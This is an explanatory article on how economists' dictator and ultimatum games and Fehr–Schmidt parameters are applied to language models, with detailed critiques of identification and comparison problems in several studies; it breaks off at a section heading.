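# Inequality aversion and time discounting as measured in language models: what economic-game experiments can and cannot establish

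## How a choice in a game becomes a number

Inequality aversion is a willingness to give up money to narrow the gap between one's own payoff and another person's. Time discounting is valuing a payoff less the longer one has to wait for it. Economists have measured both in human subjects for decades, using short games and choices between sums of money. They report the results as parameters, which are numbers that describe, for example, how much someone minds having less than another player or how steeply the value of money falls with delay.

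Since about 2023, researchers have run the same experiments on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and others. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, tested ten that anyone can download. The same arithmetic can be applied to a model's choices with little trouble, but the result may not mean what it does for a person. Following a single choice all the way to the parameter helps show why.

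### Two games about dividing money

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot change the result. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests a division and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. People who cared only about their own money would keep the whole sum as dictators. As responders, they would accept any positive offer, so a proposer would offer the smallest amount possible.

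Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 37 papers and found that proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40 percent of the pot on average and that responders reject 16 percent of offers. Dictators give less, but they still typically give around 20 percent, according to Fehr and Charness (2024) in *Social Preferences*. One likely reason for the difference is that proposers are motivated by fear of rejection as well as a wish to be fair, whereas a dictator's gift can't be rejected. Researchers who want to isolate concern for the other player therefore tend to use the dictator game.

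### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

A utility function gives every outcome a score, such that the person chooses the outcome with the highest one. The function that nearly all the language-model studies borrow dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people share in bargaining experiments and yet behave selfishly in competitive markets. For two players it reads:

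U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

"Own" and "other" are the two payoffs. The score starts from the player's own money and subtracts α for every dollar the player is behind, or β for every dollar the player is ahead, so α is the envy parameter and β is the guilt parameter. Only one penalty applies at a time, because the "max" sets the other to zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is no smaller than β. They set no upper limit on α, but they keep β below 1, since a person with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away just to shrink their own lead.

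*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found human averages of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. If two players split $100 70/30, their payoffs differ by $40. A player with these average parameters who gets $70 scores 70 − 0.331 × 40, or about 56.8. If the same player gets $30, the score is 30 − 0.467 × 40, or about 11.3. An even split gives each player a score of 50.

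A responder with these parameters accepts the 30, because 11.3 is better than the zero from rejecting. In general, a responder accepts any share above α/(1 + 2α), here about 24 percent of the pot. The same person as dictator keeps everything, because 100/0 scores 66.9, against 56.8 for 70/30 and 50 for an even split. Each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving raises the dictator's score only when 2β is greater than 1. A dictator therefore gives exactly half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

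Fehr and Schmidt concede that their formula, which uses a straight-line penalty for inequality, doesn't account for dictators who give something but less than half. They cite a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 percent gave half and the remaining 60 percent gave something in between. They propose a curved penalty instead. The straight-line version can still get the average right. When Fehr and Schmidt matched it to ultimatum data, they gave 40 percent of people a β of 0.6 and everyone else 0.25 or less. As dictators, the first group would give half and everyone else nothing, so the average gift would be 20 percent of the pot, which is the typical human figure, even though nobody would give an in-between amount. A good fit to an average is therefore weak evidence that the formula describes how any individual chooses.

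The human benchmark is loose as well. Around 40 percent of the envy estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected are zero or negative. Envy comes out higher in strategic games, where the other player can respond, and guilt comes out higher in tasks where one person decides alone. So "more inequality-averse than humans" depends a good deal on which human task supplied the comparison. (The letters are a trap too. Cook and colleagues attach α to guilt and β to envy, so a reader has to swap them before comparing.)

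### Three ways to discount the future

Choices about time call for another formula. Under exponential discounting a payoff loses the same fraction of its value in every period of delay: its present value is the amount multiplied by δ^t, where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 and t counts the periods. Under hyperbolic discounting the present value is the amount divided by (1 + k × delay), and the discount rate k sets the steepness. The fall is fast at first and slow later. Present-biased discounting, in its usual "quasi-hyperbolic" form, is exponential with one extra markdown, b, on everything that does not arrive immediately: amount × b × δ^t. (Many papers write β for this markdown, which has nothing to do with guilt.)

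Suppose a person regards $100 in a week as worth $95 today. All three formulas can reproduce that answer, but they then give different values for $100 in a year.

| Formula | Parameters, per week | Value today of $100 in 1 week | Value today of $100 in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ = 0.95 | $95 | $7 |
| Hyperbolic | k = 0.0526 | $95 | $27 |
| Present-biased | b = 0.96, δ = 0.99 | $95 | $57 |

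The shape of the discount curve affects behaviour as well as valuation. If the hyperbolic discounter can have $100 now or $104 in a week, they take the $100, because the $104 is worth only $98.80 to them now. If both dates are a year later, they prefer to wait the extra week for the $104. Cheung (2024) describes this switch, called a preference reversal, as a consequence of being more impatient about the near future than the far future. The exponential discounter takes the earlier sum in both cases.

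Human data mostly don't fit the exponential curve. Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2010), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, found clear present bias and high discount rates that fell as either the delay or the amount increased. Ericson and Laibson treat the matter as settled, saying that researchers have moved on from whether the exponential model is accurate to which model best explains the departures from it.

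Experimenters locate a person on one of these curves by varying the immediate sum until the person switches between taking it and waiting for the later one. If someone is indifferent between $800 now and $1,000 in a year, then 1,000/(1 + 12k) = 800, and k is about 0.021 per month. Calculating k this way assumes that $1,000 is worth exactly ten times as much to the person as $100. Andreoni and Sprenger (2009), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, identify this assumption as a well-known source of bias. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year. If utility rises in proportion to money, their yearly δ is 100/121, or 0.83. If utility rises with the square root of money, the same answer gives a δ of 10/11, or 0.91, which implies more patience.

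Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Time Preferences* that choices between earlier and later money depend partly on things other than time preference. A person who doubts that the later payment will arrive may take the earlier one even if they are patient.

### From choices to parameters

Experimenters observe only choices, so they must infer α, β and δ. They rely on revealed preference, the practice of inferring what an agent values from its choices, provided that those choices are consistent. Consistent choices can be described as if the person were maximising a utility function, whatever is going on in their head. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and then C over A has given no ranking for such a function to express. Cook and colleagues apply this approach directly to language models by treating a model's outputs in structured tasks as choices.

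Real choosers are inconsistent, so a strict consistency requirement would exclude most of the data. A random utility model relaxes this requirement by adding a random disturbance to each option's utility score, U, and assuming the chooser takes the option with the higher total on that occasion. Cook and colleagues draw the disturbance from a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice because it leads to a simple formula in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(U/λ). The noise parameter, λ, sets how much the disturbance matters.

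If a dictator has a β of 0.6 and can choose only between 50/50 and 70/30, the even split scores 50 and the uneven one 46. The dictator picks the even split 98 percent of the time with λ = 1, 73 percent with λ = 4, and just over half the time with λ = 40. Estimation works in the opposite direction, starting from many observed choices and searching for the α, β and λ that would have made those choices most probable.

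The search nearly always returns a number, but the data may not determine that number uniquely. This is the problem of identification, and two choices are enough to show it. A subject chooses "$10 for me, $10 for the other player" over "$12 for me, $2 for the other", then chooses "$14 for me, $8 for the other" over the same even split. An inequality-averse chooser with a β of 0.4 would make both choices, because the even split scores 10, the $12/$2 split 8 and the $14/$8 split 11.6.

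Now take an altruist who ignores gaps and adds 60 percent of their own payoff to 40 percent of the other player's, no matter who has more. The scores are again 10, 8 and 11.6, because the two formulas are algebraically the same as long as the chooser is never behind. No number of such questions can distinguish the two choosers. Telling them apart requires an offer that puts the chooser behind, such as $9 for the chooser and $16 for the other player in place of $10 each. The altruist accepts (11.8 against 10). The inequality-averse chooser refuses, since giving up a dollar to fall behind can only lower the score.

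Even if the Fehr–Schmidt formula is right, those two choices leave its parameters largely undetermined. Any β between 0.2 and about 0.67 fits both choices perfectly, and α could be anything, because the chooser never had less than the other player. The same problem with α arises in the dictator game, where human subjects almost never give away more than half and so almost never end up with less. Fehr and Charness accordingly call the classic games good evidence that social preferences exist but a poor tool for determining their properties.

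### A language model as the subject

Researchers run these games on a language model by sending it text. Ross and colleagues used a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to give the rules and the required answer format. A user prompt then described the particular turn, for instance by telling the model that it had 10 dollars and asking how much it would offer. The model returned an offer, a calculation of what each side would receive and a reason. Ross and colleagues sent each prompt 100 times and repeated this over 56 variations of the game. They also ran a competence test and fitted parameters only for models that correctly calculated both players' payoffs in at least about four out of five answers, because a choice can't be used to measure guilt if the model got the payoffs wrong.

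The 100 answers differ because a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software draws from them at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely continuation. Experimenters can therefore partly control the noise in the data, which they can never do with people. If the whole answer were a single draw and followed the random utility formula exactly, doubling the temperature would double the fitted λ.

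A more fundamental difference from a human laboratory is that no one pays a language model. Economists pay their human subjects according to what they choose, and Fehr and Charness report generous behaviour even at stakes of up to $10,000. For a model, a pot of $510 is only text in the prompt, and it loses nothing by giving half away, so the usual reason for trusting choices over talk is missing. Ross and colleagues admit that their design assumes a model's stated choices match what it would actually do.

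Separate runs also share no memory, so a model cannot build a reputation or learn from earlier rounds. Economists try to create roughly the same conditions by having anonymous strangers play once. But the model's training text includes a great deal of economics, and Cook and colleagues warn that a model which recognises the game may answer "more like an economics student than a simulated agent". Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original experiments for this reason, but still could not rule out that some answers came from memorised studies.

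After pretraining, developers adjust chat models using human judgments of which answers are better, and people favour answers that seem helpful, polite and fair. Cook and colleagues expect that this training may lead a model to choose an answer that pleases the user over one with a higher payoff. The prompt in one version of their dictator game describes a pot to be divided "between us", which makes the user the recipient. An offer of half could then reflect either a dislike of unequal payoffs or a trained habit of being nice to the user.

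It is also unclear what counts as one subject. In a human study, 100 answers usually come from 100 people, and their spread shows how people differ. With a language model, one subject may mean the model, the model with a particular prompt, or a single sampled answer. Some researchers add a persona to the prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a described person, and count each persona as a separate subject. Suppose a model gives half in 70 of 100 runs and nothing in the other 30. Among people, this split would suggest two types, fair and selfish. From one model, it might reflect a single chooser with a noisy rule, and a random utility model assumes that it does. The definition of a subject also affects the error bars, because a thousand more runs of one prompt give a very precise estimate for that prompt but no information about what a different wording would produce.

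### Four things a fitted parameter might mean

Suppose all of this is done carefully and the estimated guilt parameter for a language model is 0.6. The most modest reading is that 0.6 summarises the model's offers in one figure, much as an average does. That reading requires only that the fit is decent and that the offers narrow the parameter down enough for the figure not to be arbitrary.

A reader usually also wants the number to predict answers in another game or under another description of the same game. Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing this in people by estimating each person's parameters in one experiment and checking them against the same person's behaviour in others. Cook and colleagues similarly ask whether a discount factor is a "deep" parameter, one that stays the same when the wages and benefits in a job-search problem change.

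A parameter can predict a model's choices without corresponding to anything inside the model. A model that had only learned to answer "half" whenever it was asked to divide a sum would look strongly guilt-averse in every such task. If 0.6 corresponds to something inside the model that causes its answers, then some internal state tracks the gap between the payoffs, and changing that state would change the offers. Evidence for this has to come from the network's internal activity. Researchers can read and change that activity directly, which gives them an advantage over those who study people.

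The last possible claim is that the model wants equality. Despite their title, Cook and colleagues reject this claim in their opening lines: "LLMs don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient." They use the language of preference only to describe regularities in behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt were cautious about motives even in humans. Their formula doesn't explain why α and β are positive, and they allow that a person who turns down a low offer may dislike the inequality itself or may be reacting to the proposer's apparent intentions.

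## The Federal Reserve dictator game: estimating inequality aversion in open-weight models

Cook and colleagues ran their dictator game on ten open-weight (freely downloadable) models, all released in 2025 or earlier. Eight are fairly small: three from the French company Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo 2 from the research institute AllenAI. The other two, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, are several times larger, and the researchers used them in only some of the exercises. They left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because the results would be hard for others to reproduce.

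The paper's main finding from this game is that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. Most of the models did make generous offers, but it is much less clear that these offers support the fitted estimates of inequality aversion, or that the paper's human figures are the right comparison.

### A dictator game in which the recipient can refuse

In the ordinary dictator game, the recipient makes no decision. Cook and colleagues let the recipient accept or reject the offer, as in the ultimatum game, but changed the effect of a rejection. Player A offers Player B a share p of the pot. If B accepts, B gets that share and A keeps the rest. If B rejects, A keeps the whole pot. A rejection therefore hurts only B, and A has no financial reason to offer anything. The researchers treat a positive offer as a sign that A cares about B's payoff.

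That inference requires the model to notice the rule, which appears only in the last sentence of a description that otherwise fits an ordinary ultimatum game. Some of the written rationales suggest that models missed it. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3, which offered nothing or next to nothing, wrote: "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Both remarks make sense in an ultimatum game, but here a rejection would have given the model the full pot, so it had no reason to seek acceptance. A model's stated rationale is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. But if Phi 4 expected a low offer to cost it money, its 40 percent offer was at least partly self-interested.

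The refusal rule probably doesn't explain all of the generosity, because Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller Meta model, was also generous in a plain dictator game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it 100 units of money to share with an anonymous recipient, and it gave away 46.4 percent on average.

### What the models offered

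Cook and colleagues worded the game in three ways. The first-person prompt makes the user the recipient. The third-person prompt describes Players A and B and tells the model that it is Player A. The adviser prompt asks the model to help Player A choose, and adds that Player A wants as many points as possible. The researchers also varied the size of the pot and asked for a rationale in some prompts. They collected about 120 answers per model and ran a regression to see which of these changes affected the answers. The averages below come from that regression and apply to prompts that did not request a rationale.

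| Model | First person: offer to the user | Third person: offer as Player A | Adviser: recommended offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
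| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 35% |

As Player A, eight of the ten models offered close to half on average. Gemma 3 offered nothing under any of the three wordings. Several models' answers cluster near zero and near half, with little in between, which the averages don't show.

The table doesn't support niceness to the user as a general explanation for why models offer half. Both Mistral Small models and both Phi 4 Reasoning models offered the user clearly less than they offered an anonymous Player B. Only Maverick and the basic Phi 4 offered the user markedly more.

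The results in the adviser column are harder to explain by a preference for equality. The prompt states Player A's goal outright, and an offer of zero achieves it. Five models recommended zero or close to it, but OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away more than half. They may have put fairness ahead of the instruction, but it seems more likely that they failed to infer what the rejection rule implied or repeated a familiar answer about bargaining games. So these two models' offers of half as Player A are weak evidence of inequality aversion.

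To check the models' comprehension, the researchers ran a variant called the pie game, in which Player A divides the pot into two accounts and Player B picks one. A selfish Player A should divide the pot equally, because B will take the larger account. All eight smaller models split it roughly equally. Their averages were within about five percentage points of half, except for Mistral Small 3.1, which was up to ten points above it.

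This check is stronger evidence for some models than for others. Gemma 3's answer went from zero in the dictator game to about half in the pie game, so it was evidently responding to the rules. OLMo 2 answered about half in both, so it could have passed the pie game without understanding it, by answering "half" to any question about dividing money.

Pot size made no detectable difference to most models' offers in the dictator game. The regression detected an effect for OLMo 2 and Llama 4 Scout, but it rounds to zero at the three decimal places printed. Cook and colleagues regard this as evidence that the models have consistent preferences. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that pot size won't matter, because doubling every payoff doubles every score and leaves the ranking of offers unchanged. But a model that answered "half" out of fixed habit would produce the same result.

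### From offers to fitted parameters

To estimate the parameters, Cook and colleagues write the Fehr–Schmidt score in shares of the pot and assume that B accepts whatever A offers. With β for guilt and α for envy, an offer of p gives Player A a score of

U(p) = (1 − p) − β × max(1 − 2p, 0) − α × max(2p − 1, 0)

The guilt penalty applies to offers below half and the envy penalty to offers above half. The researchers restrict p to steps of 10 percent and add the random disturbance described earlier, so the probability of each offer is proportional to exp(U(p)/λ). They then choose the values of α, β and λ that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability this rule gives to a model's whole set of answers. The paper reports the estimates as natural logarithms. Phi 4's guilt parameter, for example, appears as 0.394, so its actual value is e^0.394, or about 1.48.

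| Model | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |

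Eight of the nine guilt parameters are above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. Taken literally, OLMo 2's parameters imply that it would choose for both players to get nothing over taking $70 and leaving the other player $30, and Phi 4's parameters imply that it would choose for both to get nothing over keeping the whole pot. The game has no option to destroy money, so the experiment did not test either prediction.

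Cook and colleagues don't say which prompts they used for these estimates, and for some models the choice matters a lot. A maximum-likelihood fit of this kind should reproduce the average offer in the data. The parameters for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43 percent, close to its offer as Player A (44 percent) but far from its offer to the user (16 percent). Maverick's parameters imply about 21 percent, close to its offer to the user (20 percent) but far from its offer as Player A (2 percent). The two rows may therefore describe behaviour under different prompts.

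### An equal split sets only a lower bound on guilt

Without noise, a divider gives nothing if the guilt parameter β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above, so a β of 0.51 produces the same offer as a β of 5. If a model always offers half, we can infer only that β exceeds 0.5. A figure as specific as 1.48 comes from the noise assumption, which makes the estimate depend on how often the model offers something other than half.

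With Phi 4's fitted parameters, for example, an offer of half scores 0.50. An offer of 40 percent leaves Phi 4 with 60 percent of the pot and a lead of 20 percentage points, so it scores 0.60 − 1.48 × 0.20, or about 0.30. Keeping everything scores 1 − 1.48, or −0.48. Half therefore scores about 0.20 more than 40 percent and about 0.98 more than zero. Dividing these differences by λ and taking exponentials shows that half is about 1.9 times as likely as 40 percent and about 23 times as likely as zero.

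Cook and colleagues describe λ as "quite small" and say that noise is not the main explanation for the models' behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If the possible offers run from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten, the fitted formula has Phi 4 offering half, its highest-scoring option, only about 42 percent of the time. It offers 40 percent about 22 percent of the time, 30 percent about 12 percent of the time and 60 percent about 10 percent of the time. The random disturbance to each option's score has a standard deviation of about 0.40, twice the difference in score between offering half and offering 40 percent.

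OLMo 2 has a guilt parameter of 3.68 and Phi 4 has one of 1.48. Both are above 0.5, so both models' preferred offer is half. With similar values of λ, the higher figure means that OLMo 2 made offers below half less often. That could come from a stronger dislike of being ahead, but it could equally come from a more rigid habit of answering "half" or from a lower sampling temperature.

### Why the data cannot separate guilt from noise

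A more serious problem is that no amount of data from this game could determine all three parameters. Compare half with an offer ten points lower and one ten points higher. According to the formula,

Pr(50%) / Pr(40%) = exp(0.1 × (2β − 1)/λ)

Pr(50%) / Pr(60%) = exp(0.1 × (1 + 2α)/λ)

Each further step of ten points multiplies the ratio by the same factor again, so the two quantities (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ fix the probability of every possible offer. Three unknowns enter the likelihood only through two combinations. One can choose almost any value for the noise and then adjust guilt and envy to compensate, without changing a single predicted probability. These sets of parameters all fit Phi 4's answers equally well:

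| Noise (λ) | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 0.31 (published) | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| 1.00 | 3.64 | 6.91 |

This is a failure of identification in the strict sense. If envy can't be negative, Phi 4's answers are compatible with any guilt parameter from about 0.71 upwards. Fehr and Schmidt also require guilt to be below 1. The published value is one point on a line of parameter values that fit the answers equally well, and it lies outside the range the original theory allows.

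The same calculation gives a minimum guilt of between 0.70 and 0.90 for seven of the models, including Phi 4. Maverick's guilt could be anything from zero to about 0.46. OLMo 2 has a higher minimum, about 1.5, because offers above half are more common than offers below half in its fit. A Fehr–Schmidt divider whose guilt is below 1 can't produce that pattern unless envy is negative, which would mean that the divider likes having less than the other player. The formula may be wrong for OLMo 2.

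The paper's standard errors do not reflect any of this. For Phi 4, they imply a 95 percent interval for guilt of roughly 1.3 to 1.6. Cook and colleagues obtained them by bootstrapping, or re-estimating the parameters on many random resamples of the answers. The interval is probably narrow because the computer search stops wherever it first reaches the line of equally good fits. If each search starts from the same place, the resampled estimates will be close together however long the line is. The researchers later say that the Fehr–Schmidt model is flexible enough to "rationalize essentially any observed behavior" in this game, which undercuts their use of the good fit as evidence that the language models have well-defined preferences.

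The problem is that the pot is fixed. When the divider is ahead, the divider's share determines the lead, so someone who keeps 70 percent is ahead by 40 percent of the pot. The lead can't change unless the divider's payoff also changes, so the data don't show how much money the model would give up to reduce the lead by a given amount.

Changing the cost of giving would fix this. Dodivers and Rafai, in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated an earlier dictator experiment on ChatGPT with a multiplier applied to whatever the model gave away. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with multipliers of 4 and 0.25. If the recipient gets four dollars for every dollar given, payoffs are equal when the dictator gives away 20 percent, which is worthwhile if the guilt parameter is above 0.2. If the recipient gets only 25 cents per dollar, equality requires giving away 80 percent, which is worthwhile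 only if the guilt parameter is above 0.8. Testing several multipliers would therefore put upper and lower bounds on the guilt parameter. It would also reveal whether a model keeps answering "half" when half no longer produces equal payoffs.

### Envy, and the missing estimate for Gemma 3

The evidence for the envy parameters is even weaker. A divider falls behind only by offering more than half. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits a broader preference model to language models' choices, notes that allocations on both sides of equality are the informative data. Offers above half are rare in a dictator game, and envy isn't needed to explain this, because a divider who is completely selfish, or who feels guilt but no envy, wouldn't make them either. That is why an envy parameter of zero fits Phi 4's answers as well as the published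 1.82.

If a model never offers more than half, the likelihood keeps improving as the envy parameter rises, so the search has no natural stopping point. If it occasionally offers more than half, the estimate depends on how often. Maverick has the highest envy parameter in the paper, at 3.30, and Cook and colleagues describe it as the model most averse to envy. But its average offer was 20 percent or less under every wording, so it almost never left itself with less than the other player. Its estimate mostly reflects the absence of offers above half, which a selfish player would have no reason to make.

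Gemma 3 has no row in the table because it always offered zero. With no variation in its answers, the best fit has no noise, and every guilt parameter below 0.5 then predicts the data perfectly. Similarly, if a model always offered exactly half, every value above 0.5 would fit perfectly.

Cook and colleagues infer that Gemma 3's guilt parameter must be very low. The model's rationales do appeal to rational self-interest, but its offers establish only that the parameter is below 0.5. The average human estimate is also below 0.5.

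### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could estimate except Maverick shows "notably stronger inequality aversion" than human subjects typically do. They compare the models with human averages from an early version of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022). They report these averages, in logs, as −0.86 for the parameter they call α and −0.71 for the one they call β.

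The first figure, −0.86, belongs to the wrong parameter. It is the logarithm of 0.425, the human average for α in the meta-analysis, where α stands for envy, as it usually does. In the Federal Reserve paper α stands for guilt, so the researchers compared human envy with the models' guilt. The human average for guilt in that version of the meta-analysis is 0.291, or −1.23 in logs. The other figure, −0.71, converts to 0.49, which matches neither average.

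Correcting the mistake widens the gap between models and people, since human guilt is lower than the paper implies. The gap also widens with the updated meta-analysis, in which Nunnari and Pozzi estimate average guilt at 0.331. For tasks like the dictator game, where one person decides alone, they estimate about 0.37 for guilt and 0.24 for envy.

The human and model estimates still aren't on the same scale. None of the 144 human guilt estimates in the updated meta-analysis exceeds 1, but Nunnari and Pozzi point out that some experimental designs couldn't have produced a higher value. In one well-known combination of ultimatum and dictator games, the guilt estimate must fall between 0 and 1. The Federal Reserve estimates aren't capped at 1. The human studies also rely mostly on menus of fixed payoffs, many of which trade off equality against the total amount of money. Only three of the 42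 studies used a standard dictator game to estimate guilt.

A fairer test would fit the same formula to human dictators' gifts. Zhang and colleagues cite an average human gift of about 28 percent. If nobody gives more than half and λ is 0.31, as for Phi 4, the fitted human guilt parameter is about 0.66, twice the meta-analytic average. With an average gift of 20 percent, as in Fehr and Charness's review, the parameter is about 0.23. Both values are well below Phi 4's 1.48, so the method doesn't account for the whole difference between this model and people, but the size of the difference depends on which human average one uses and on the noise level, which the data can't determine.

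Comparing the offers directly is simpler and requires no fitting. As Player A, eight of the ten models gave away between 44 and 54 percent on average, while human dictators give between 20 and 28 percent. Those models were more generous than the average person, at least under that wording and if they understood the rule about refusals. When Cook and colleagues retold the game as a currency trade, many of the offers fell sharply. About a fifth of the human dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues also gave half. The models' generosity may not come from a dislike of inequality, since an altruist who values the other player's money could also give half.

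## Ultimatum games: separating envy, guilt and fear of rejection

Dictators almost never leave themselves with less than the other player, so their gifts reveal very little about envy. Responders in an ultimatum game often face offers that would leave them with less, and they can avoid that only by giving up money. Their refusals therefore show how much they will give up to avoid being behind. Proposers' offers are harder to interpret, because someone who cares only about money may still offer half for fear of ending up with nothing.

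### What refusals reveal about envy

Suppose the proposer offers a share s of the pot, with s below half, and keeps 1 − s. A responder who accepts is behind by 1 − 2s and gets a Fehr–Schmidt score of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting scores zero, since both players get nothing. At the smallest share the responder will accept, the two scores are equal, which gives

α = s/(1 − 2s)

A responder who accepts offers as low as 20 percent has an envy parameter of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, while one who accepts nothing below 40 percent has a parameter of 0.4/0.2, or 2. The guilt parameter doesn't affect these estimates because the responder isn't ahead. Beliefs don't affect them either, because the responder moves last and knows what each answer will pay.

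The formula becomes very steep as the smallest acceptable share approaches half. A share of 45 percent implies an envy parameter (α) of 4.5, and 49 percent implies 24.5, so a small error in measuring a high threshold has a large effect on the estimate. Whole-dollar offers also make the estimate less precise, especially when the pot is small. A responder who accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 0.125, but one who accepts $1 out of $3 could have any α up to 1.

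### Why an offer reveals little about guilt

A completely selfish proposer, who feels no guilt, might believe that responders accept a 10 percent offer three times in ten, a 30 percent offer seven times in ten and an even split every time. The proposer would expect these offers to earn 27, 49 and 50 percent of the pot on average, so the even split would be the best of the three. If the same proposer believed that responders accept anything above zero, the best offer would be the smallest one possible.

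In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a proposer whose guilt parameter, β, is above 0.5 offers half regardless of what they think the responder will accept, just as they would in the dictator game. A proposer with a lower β offers less than half only if they think the responder is likely enough to accept. An offer below half therefore shows that β is no higher than 0.5, while an offer of half is compatible with any β. To learn more, an experimenter has to find out which offers the proposer expects the responder to refuse, or have the same subject also play the dictator game and see how much the offer changes.

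### The first estimates, and a guilt formula that runs backwards

Ross and colleagues had their models play both proposer and responder, mostly with pots of a few dollars. Six of the nine models passed the competence test on calculating payoffs: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The test mostly checks subtraction, so a model could pass it without being able to work out how a rejection affects the proposer or predict sensibly which offers a responder would refuse.

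Ross and colleagues concluded that the models generally show more guilt and less envy than people. They estimated envy with the formula above, taking the smallest acceptable offer to be the lowest one a model accepted more than half the time. Most of the models accepted lower offers than people do. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, which Ross and colleagues treat as extremely high envy. But under the formula an even split scores higher than nothing however large α is, so envy can't explain rejecting an even split.

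A more serious problem is that Ross and colleagues calculate the guilt parameter, β, as 1 minus the average share offered, so a more generous proposer gets a lower β.

| Model | Average offer | Guilt (β) by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |

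A proposer who offered nothing would get a guilt parameter of 1. Human proposers, who offer about 40 percent on average, would get 0.60, which is higher than the parameter for any of the six models. Ross and colleagues took their human figures from Fehr and Schmidt, who had derived them differently, and so found the models more guilt-averse than people.

The formula does work for a different task, in which the subject chooses between keeping a whole pot P while the other player gets nothing, and both players getting x. Keeping the pot gives a utility of P − βP and the equal payoffs give a utility of x, so if the subject is indifferent between them, β = 1 − x/P. A higher x means that the subject needs more money to give up the lead. Ross and colleagues, who credit their method to a 2011 human study by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, replace x, the amount both players receive, with the proposer's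 offer.

Later work seems to have used the same formula. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested Google's Gemma 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, but only Gemma played the ultimatum game (Qwen played a gambling game). They used pots of 2 to 10 and 100 repetitions, and estimated Gemma's guilt at 0.542 and its envy at 0.454. They conclude that Gemma reverses the usual human pattern, in which envy is stronger than guilt. Ross and colleagues' formula gives a guilt parameter of 0.542 for an average offer of about 46 percent, and Gemma's offers averaged 46 to 48 percent in the versions where Corazzini and colleagues assigned the players a gender. Offers that close to half barely constrain the guilt parameter.

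The envy estimate is also odd, because Gemma accepted any positive offer, while an envy parameter of 0.454 implies that it would refuse anything below 24 percent of the pot. The small pots probably explain this, since the smallest positive offer is a large share of a pot of three or four. Corazzini and colleagues call 0.454 much lower than the human figure because their benchmark is 0.6 to 1.0, but it is almost identical to the human average of 0.467 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

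### Offers above half

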